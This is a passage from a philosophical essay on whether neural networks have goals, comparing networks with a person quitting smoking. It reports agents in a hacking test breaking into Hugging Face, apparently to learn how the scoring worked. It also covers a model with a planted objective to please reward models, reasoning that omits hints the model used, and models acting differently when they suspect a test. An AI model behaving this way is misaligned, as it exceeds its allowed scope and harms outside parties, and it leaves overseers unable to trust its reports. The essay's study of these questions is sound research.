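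A similar test would work for the language model with the planted objective. The experimenter could train it on new documents saying that reward models have begun to dislike chocolate. She would check in a separate conversation that the model can report this, and then ask for recipes without scoring them. If the model used to add stray chocolate to 60% of recipes and now does so in 15%, while its use of another flaw falls only from 50% to 45%, then D is 45 − 5 = 40 points. Adding chocolate would then depend on a belief about what reward models like, which is what we mean by saying that the model does it to please them. If D is near zero, the behavior is a habit left by training.

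### Measuring goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024 gives a number for how well a goal predicts a system's decisions. Suppose that a mouse repeatedly chooses between *n* routes, one of which leads to cheese. We assume that it wants the cheese but chooses imperfectly, with a number β for how consistently it takes the better route, as in the formula for Daw's participants. We then pick the β that best fits what the mouse actually does. In this simple case, the score is

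$$G = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here π_β(*a*) is the probability that the assumed mouse takes route *a*, and the average is over the routes that the real mouse takes. The score shows how much better the goal predicts the mouse's choices than guessing at random would. With two routes, a mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1, and a mouse that goes either way equally often scores 0. A mouse that goes towards the cheese nine times out of ten scores

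$$0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 1 \approx 0.53$$

Langosco and colleagues used a related method in small grid worlds. They compared how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were just following fixed instructions. When the goal moved and the agent went to the goal's old location, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.9999. For an agent that had memorized one path and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 0.07.

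Rajcic and Søgaard object that such scores mix up what a system pursues with what it is able to do. Their example, a stone in the maze, cannot move towards the cheese or away from it. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that the stone scores 0, since they proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot influence. But a score of 0 then doesn't distinguish a system that doesn't care about an outcome from one that can't affect it. Everitt and colleagues handle this better by first measuring what a system can do and then how much of that ability it uses for the task.

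The objection about other agents is harder to answer. Two mice might smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one turns away, the second has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first expects the second to do. The measure assumes that nothing else in the maze makes decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that including the other mouse's reasoning soon makes the calculation intractable. This matters for language models, which work with people and increasingly with each other.

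Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, used the inside of the network instead. They reasoned that a system which earns reward in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one that earns it everywhere. Their measure is the ratio

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{sparse reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{ordinary reward})}$$

where π is the system's policy. They estimate the ratio with a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two kinds of system apart. If it considers a policy 80% likely to come from sparse reward, and both kinds were equally common to begin with, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They tried an analogous method on the language model LLaMA-2-7B. Some copies learned to solve maths problems with corrections on every token of the answer, and others with corrections on only one token. A classifier that saw the activity inside these copies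 could also rank copies that had trained on different problems, and it placed those with corrections on ten tokens in between.

This probably has little to do with goals. A model that receives corrections on one token is still predicting text, and the classifier may only detect how the model was trained. Even if the measure works, it would show how goal-directed a network is but not what its goal is.

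Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such search inside a network will succeed, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two easy sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. The experiment gives only limited support to their doubt, because few people would say that a program that sorts points into two groups has a goal, and the successful studies of Sokoban and the maze read a network's activity while it was working, not its parameters.

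Their more philosophical argument is that a goal can depend on things outside the system. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without registering that it is cheese. Langosco and colleagues created a similar situation by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offering it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Neither its training nor its behaviour before the test settled whether it was pursuing the line or the colour. But its tendency to go for yellow things is a fact about the agent, which researchers discovered by experiment. Goal attributions are therefore incomplete, but they are not a matter of taste.

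### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

People sometimes have to attribute a goal to networks after something has gone wrong, when they can no longer choose the conditions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

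This attribution is like those Ana's friends make. The evidence was the agents' actions, written reasoning and messages to each other, and included over 70,000 messages and files. Written reasoning is useful evidence, but like people's explanations of their own behaviour, it may not accurately describe what caused an action. The attribution also covers a group in which only about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

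The two motives should lead to different behaviour if someone gives the agents a full description of how the scoring works. Agents that want to understand the scoring should lose interest in breaking in, while agents that want the answers should keep trying. An investigator could run this experiment in a sealed copy of the test, giving some groups of agents the description, some the answers and some neither.

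## Differences between people and networks

METR's investigators worked out what the agents were after by reading their messages, much as Ana's friends work out what she wants by listening to her. But Ana and her friends are all human, whereas the investigators and the agents are different kinds of thing. Anyone who argues from brains to networks has to show that this difference matters less than it seems to, especially at step 4, the claim that whatever makes it true that a person has a goal can also be present in a network.

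### Judging others by oneself

Ana's friends have two ways to guess whether she will smoke at a party. They can apply what they know about smokers, or they can imagine standing there with a drink and a craving and notice what they would feel like doing. Philosophers such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman defend simulation theory, the view that people rely heavily on this kind of imagination. A friend who simulates Ana doesn't need to know how cravings work, because she can use her own brain's response to the imagined situation. But she will misjudge anyone whose brain works differently.

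Imagining oneself in a network's place can be a poor way to predict its behavior. Someone who imagined walking through a maze without doors would probably ignore a key, but GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up keys in such mazes. She might also expect the model to get bored, and she wouldn't expect it to start repeating patterns that had built up in its text. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, warned in *Talking about Large Language Models* that a chatbot can create the illusion of a thinking creature, although such systems are "fundamentally not like us".

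Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether a chatbot has reasons for what it writes. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe the listener may know it. If a chatbot is really conversing, something like a want and a belief should produce its words. Frankish points out that we can't rule out such states just because a mechanism produces the words, since neural mechanisms produce ours too.

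A defender of the human precedent can attribute goals to networks without relying on simulation. McGregor and Chrisley allow that some everyday notions may fit only creatures like us. Forgetting, for example, presumably reflects limits of the brain. But they think beliefs and goals have a more general logic, by which we should expect an agent to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true.

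They illustrate this with the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists give to children. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves the marble to another box. When the psychologist asks where Sally will look for the marble, young children tend to point to where it is now. The imaginary scientist would not understand the question, because "looking for" something involves a goal. Since she still arrives at notions like belief and goal, those notions do not depend on her resembling what she observes.

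This difference doesn't undermine step 4, but it weakens the evidence people usually give for it. Our impression that a chatbot wants to please us tells us little until somebody changes the situation and checks what the chatbot does. Language models are a special case because they learned from human writing, so simulating them as if they were people will often give the right prediction. But *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) cites early evidence that this holds mainly in dialogue. Outside dialogue, a model behaves much as it did before assistant training, and may produce strings of formatted data that would make no sense as something a person said.

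### Bodies and drives

Ana's body keeps renewing some of her wants. She gets hungry every few hours whatever she has decided, and she keeps enjoying company. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, proposed an explanation for this steadiness in his 2022 essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the striatum and some other regions, starts out with almost no knowledge and learns from experience. He estimates that it makes up about 96% of the human brain's volume. The steering subsystem is the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which lie deep in the brain and make up most of the rest. He thinks that genes build in its main reactions, including reactions to pain, sweetness and cold, and probably some to other people.

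On this account, the learning subsystem produces a thought, such as going to the pharmacy. Other learned circuits predict whether the thought will lead to things the steering subsystem responds to, such as food or pain. Based on these predictions and the state of the body, the steering subsystem sends back a signal that either keeps the thought going or makes the person drop it. The actual outcome then corrects the predictions. Byrnes has applied the same idea to the rats that suddenly approached the salt lever. The learned circuits predicted salt when the lever appeared, and the older parts of the brain, which have an innate response to a shortage of salt, now responded positively to that prediction.

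If Byrnes is right, a fairly separate part of the brain, the steering subsystem, influences everything a person wants. It contains nothing about cigarettes, though it might look like a goal store. Ana's wish to quit would be a learned thought that the steering subsystem keeps rewarding because the thought comes with predictions about breathing more easily or being praised by her friends. The steering subsystem resembles the program that gives a network reward during training, except that in a person it never switches off. Step 2 therefore still holds.

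Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that in typical reinforcement learning, a designer fixes both the reward and the description of the world that the learner works with. For a chess program, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Amir and colleagues think much of animal learning is easier to explain by drives within the animal, and that an animal's goals also shape how it divides up the world. For example, someone crossing a busy road attends to the pedestrian signal, while someone who wants a taxi attends to which cars are free.

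Once training ends, the network no longer receives reward, and nothing inside it builds up as hunger does while a goal goes unmet. Two things partly replace the drives. The trained weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so the tendencies that training produced persist. The developer can also repeat the same instructions at the start of every conversation. Neither brings a network back to its task the way hunger brings Ana back to the kitchen. This may be one reason the agents in the goal drift study drifted from their goals as text accumulated.

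People pursue many goals that no innate drive specifies, such as becoming a lawyer. Amir and colleagues define a goal without mentioning drives, as a ranking of the kinds of experience that an agent's behaviour could lead to. A hungry rat ranks paths that probably lead to food above the others, and when it is thirsty it ranks paths to water higher. A network could have a ranking like that. But a law student's ambition probably lasts for years because it stays connected to things she cares about anyway, such as money or her parents' approval, and the network has nothing like these to sustain its ranking.

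A network's lack of drives is therefore a poor reason to deny that it has a goal while it works on a task, but a better reason to doubt that it has lasting wants of its own or wants the things people want. This doubt might not apply to future systems. Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI that learns the way the brain does. Programmers would have to write the innate drives of such an AI, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write safe ones.

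### The weights, the character and the run

Ana has one body and one history, so it is clear who wants to stop smoking. According to Step 5, a network can also have goals, but it is less clear what those goals belong to. A company that offers a chatbot runs many copies of the same weights at once. Each conversation normally starts afresh, and the same weights can produce a patient tutor in one and a murderous pirate in another. A goal might belong to the weights, to the character, or to a single run, meaning one conversation or task.

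The philosopher David Chalmers favours something close to the run. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, a talk for the Simons Foundation, he argues that we talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Each quasi-agent is tied to the memory of one conversation rather than to the abstract model or a particular machine. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that desire, and "quasi-" leaves open whether the desire is real.

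Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. He feels that a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say whether a language model's beliefs are real. Varying the situation does show a difference between the two, though. ELIZA would keep asking questions of someone who had already told it everything, so "it turns statements into questions" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants to know more" and is just as short, much as with the chess program and its queen.

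The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a user has a single partner even within one conversation. As Keeling and Street report his view, data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may produce successive replies, connected only by a written record. He calls the lasting companion an illusion. Keeling and Street answer that a transcript connects two copies of the same weights, whereas a patient's notes do not connect an old doctor with a new one. If the new doctor had exactly the old one's memories and dispositions, it would be natural to say that the same mind had continued.

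They propose that the character has the goal. They compare a chat to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays Cadenza, a devoted bard. Roberta can predict what Cadenza will do by thinking about what he wants. But the two players' wants and beliefs explain everything the characters do, so there is no need to count four minds at the table. The players' wants and beliefs also explain what happens when Roberta does something wildly out of character and Callum stops the game to complain.

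Keeling and Street think there is no player behind a chatbot's character. The weights on their own show no steady psychology, so the simplest account that predicts well attributes the wants to the character. They add that the character isn't just the user's fantasy, unlike Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who separately guessed at Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, because nothing could prove either of them wrong, but they could check a guess about whether a chatbot will refuse a request by making the request.

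This suits goals that arise within a conversation, but it is less suited to goals that training puts into every conversation, such as the objective planted in the model that added chocolate to recipes. Keeling and Street hold that a character that has not yet appeared in any conversation is only a potential mind. Even if the weights have no mind, they could still have a lasting tendency towards some goal, which each character then shows.

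Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 paper *What Does ChatGPT Want?* offers what they call an interpretationist guide. For an interpretationist, a chatbot has whichever desires make the best sense of what it does. When someone asks about a common misconception, for example, chatbots often correct it. In those cases, a desire to help predicts their behavior better than a desire only to predict the next word, since the likeliest text on the internet may well repeat the misconception. One might attribute the second desire to chatbots because most of their training consisted of predicting the next word.

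A commenter on the blog pauldfr, evidently Goldstein, argues that much talk of role play comes from a misguided attempt to find one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. He would attribute beliefs and desires to individual agents, roughly one per conversation. The more cautious *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, finds good evidence that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

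*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes standing attitudes, such as the wish to quit that Ana still has while asleep, from attitudes that are active at the moment. In a network, standing attitudes would be encoded in the weights and active ones in the activations. By that reasoning, a standing want produced by training is in the weights and is shared by the agents in all conversations, while a want that comes from the prompt belongs to that conversation alone.

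Researchers can test whether a tendency belongs to the weights, the character or the run. They could ask the model for recipes while it plays a chef, a pirate and a nurse, each in hundreds of separate runs. If the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong equally often as all three, the tendency belongs to the weights. If only the chef adds it, the tendency belongs to the character. If the tendency appears in only some runs, and lasts for the rest of the run once it appears, it most likely belongs to the run. Results could also be mixed, since characters change within a run. Keeling and Street compare a slow drift in character with a child growing up, and a sudden change after a prompt that defeats the model's safety training with a brain injury.

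Having many copies therefore doesn't prevent goals, but it makes step 5 ambiguous. It weakens the claim that *the network* wants something, which now needs evidence from many characters. It weakens the claim that one agent wants something while it works much less. It weakens step 6 the most, because a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense is something training leaves in the weights.

The difference may also shrink. Some developers combine a language model with software that stores memories and plans, so that one agent can work on the same project for a long time. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), every viable interpretationist theory predicts that such language agents have desires, and many predict that simpler systems do too. The prediction about simpler systems is a small problem for interpretationists, because a theory that attributes desires too readily may imply that even thermometers have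 them.

### Keeping one's word

After Ana told her friends that she was quitting smoking, somebody raised an eyebrow the next time she reached for a cigarette, and she either put it back or felt she had to explain. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that everyday psychology regulates people as well as describing them. In her account, children learn which wants and beliefs go with which actions, and they learn to act in ways that others can make sense of. She compares this to chess, where learning the rules teaches people both how to play and how to understand other players' moves.

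Tadeusz Zawidzki, another philosopher, calls such practices mindshaping and includes imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms. He thinks people can read each other's minds as well as they do largely because these practices have already made them alike. If he and McGeer are right, goal attributions to people are accurate partly because people work to make them accurate.

This bears on step 4. If treating her announcement as a commitment is part of what makes it true that Ana wants to quit, a network may lack that part. A chatbot that promises to check its sums will often have no record of the promise in the next conversation, and it has no friends whose good opinion it could lose by breaking it. We should therefore expect claims about a network's goals to be less reliable over long periods than claims about a person's. The difference should be larger for vague goals, because Ana can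 decide whether a cigar counts as smoking and her friends can then hold her to that decision.

Rajcic and Søgaard add that questions about exactly what a mouse or a person wants have not come up because they have not mattered, and that any measure of goal-directedness will have to take social practices into account. When people need to settle exactly what one of them wants, they do so with each other, but nobody does this with a mouse.

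Defenders of the precedent can reply that Ana could have a goal she never told anyone about, so not every goal can depend on commitments. They can also reply that developers do something like mindshaping, far more forcefully than any friend could. Several companies have published descriptions of how their assistants should behave, and they train their models to fit those descriptions. Something similar happens on a small scale within a conversation. In an example from Keeling and Street, a user reprimands an assistant for being condescending, and the assistant apologises profusely if it later slips again.

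Ana helps choose what her friends hold her to, but a network doesn't choose the description its developers train it to fit. This may not matter much to whether a goal attribution is true, since parents also shape children who had no say. It matters more for trust, because if training has taught a model to look as if it has the announced goals, we would see a good fit between the announcement and its behaviour whether or not it would keep to those goals in a new situation.

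### Reports about oneself

Ana's friends can also ask her what she wants. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors thought this set people apart, because they experience their own goals directly. A language model will answer the same question fluently, but it learned to talk about wants from people's descriptions of their own. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the idea that such models only pass on what people have written, as a photocopier does. A photocopier can reproduce Ana's diary entry about wanting to stop smoking without wanting anything itself.

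In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how one of them adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. In another study that year, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

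Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested whether 21 language models could introspect. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave those sentences. If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. The researchers found no evidence of this.

Other results from 2025 are harder to explain by copying. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky gambles, using examples that never described this preference. The models then called themselves risk-seeking when asked. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options, such as flats to buy, according to randomly generated weights for each feature. The models could then report roughly how much each feature counted in their choices, and further training in reporting made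 them more accurate. Since the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from human text.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed models' inner states directly by adding a pattern of activity that stood for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best settings, and almost never claimed to notice an injected thought when he had added nothing. So the model's reports sometimes depend on its inner state.

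Work from 2026 gives researchers more inner states to compare with models' reports about themselves, but also shows why the comparison is difficult. According to Keeling and Street, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns inside a language model that match the emotion at work at each point in a dialogue. These patterns do not by themselves follow any particular speaker over time. If a model says it is worried while the pattern for worry is active, the worry might belong to the assistant, the user or someone they are discussing.

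A defender can say that people are unreliable reporters too. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and people denied that it had mattered. Their explanations, like the model's account of its addition, were plausible stories of the kind people usually tell. The shoppers' mistakes about their reasons don't show that they had no wants.

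A model's self-reports therefore matter little to whether step 4 is true. An interpretationist can count them as more behaviour, and a representationalist wants to know what is inside the system, regardless of what it says. But the evidence for particular attributions is weaker for a network than for a person. We usually start by trusting what a person says she wants, whereas trust in a network's reports has to be based on experiments like Plunkett's and should cover only the kinds of goal that researchers have checked.

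### How each gets its goals

Evolution could not write Ana's goals into her brain connection by connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it holds about 6 billion bits. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, which is

$$\frac{10^{14}}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 17{,}000$$

connections for every bit. Genes can specify drives and a general plan, but experience has to do most of the rest. Training, by contrast, adjusts every parameter directly.

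The human precedent for a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective is weaker than it looks. People ended up with aims that differ from evolution's partly because evolution could shape them only through the limited information in the genome, and with very slow feedback. When a person used contraception, the only correction was that she had fewer descendants. By contrast, if a network's behaviour in training shows a wrong aim, the next update can push against it. A wrong aim can still survive if it does as well in training as the right one, as in the maze with red doors.

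Direct correction also makes it less certain that a network has a goal. When a network learns by predicting text, training compares each output with the right one, regardless of what the output would cause. Ana, by contrast, had to find ways of not smoking and live with the results. A network could therefore learn the words of someone with a goal without pursuing one itself. But companies now also train language models by reinforcement on whole tasks, which reward the result and can be done in many ways. Keeping track of a person's goal may also be the easiest way to predict what that person will write.

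A small simulation shows that selection on behaviour alone does not determine inner organization. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures with brains of at most eight parts, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Genes set every connection and the creatures learned nothing during their lives, so in this respect they were closer to a network in training than to people. Researchers ran the evolution 50 times, for 60,000 generations each, and 13 runs produced creatures that did the task perfectly. In six of these runs, the parts inside the brain fed back into each other, while in the other seven, signals ran one way, from the sensors to the motors.

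All 13 creatures can be described perfectly as trying to catch small blocks. Albantakis thinks this goal could be meaningful to the creature itself only if its parts influence one another in a loop, since otherwise it is just a row of switches. That conclusion rests on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, and an interpretationist would not accept it. But the result should discourage anyone from inferring how a network works from the fact that training selected it for reaching some end. In a harder version of the game, the creatures evolved more feedback, so the demands of a task may narrow the ways a network could work.

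### What researchers can test only in networks

The philosopher David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants. Lewis didn't regard this as a real-life task, since nobody knows that much about a person. Chalmers points out that the task is more realistic for AI systems, since researchers can read every weight and find out what the system would do in conditions that have never arisen.

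He proposes that they use this to build a "thought logging" system that lists a network's beliefs and goals as they come and go. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because *kill* and *humans* would both be active in a system that aimed to kill people and in one that aimed never to.

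Chalmers discusses an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit had changed something like a belief. But when given a sentence to complete with the name of a tower in Rome, the model didn't supply "Eiffel". The editing method also currently covers only facts, not goals.

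Even with complete access to a system, researchers still need to watch what it does. Albantakis could predict her eight-part brains moment by moment but still had to ask whether the goal was their own. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* discusses a method that counts an inner state as a desire if it does the job of a desire, and raises the concern that the results of such tests may not hold under the system's normal working conditions. Outsiders also can't read the weights of the strongest commercial models, which the companies keep private.

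Repetition helps even without access to the weights. Suppose that Ana smokes at 40% of the parties where a certain friend is present and at 30% of the others, and we want to know whether the friend makes a difference. The uncertainty in the difference between two such rates, with *n* occasions of each kind, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}$$

Observing Ana at 20 parties with her friend and 20 without might take a year, and the uncertainty would still be 15 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points could easily be chance. Ana also changes over the year and remembers the earlier parties. An investigator can run a language model 1,000 times from each of two prompts that differ only in whether the friend is present. This reduces the uncertainty to about 2 points, and each run begins without memory of the others.

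An investigator can answer some questions about a network that would stay open about a person. A week without a doctor's appointment would show whether Ana buys patches to please the doctor, but her friends may never see such a week. If an agent has two possible motives, the investigator can write a prompt in which only one of them applies, run it a thousand times, and compare the results with runs in which both apply. The prompts have to be realistic, because models sometimes remark in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and may then behave differently.
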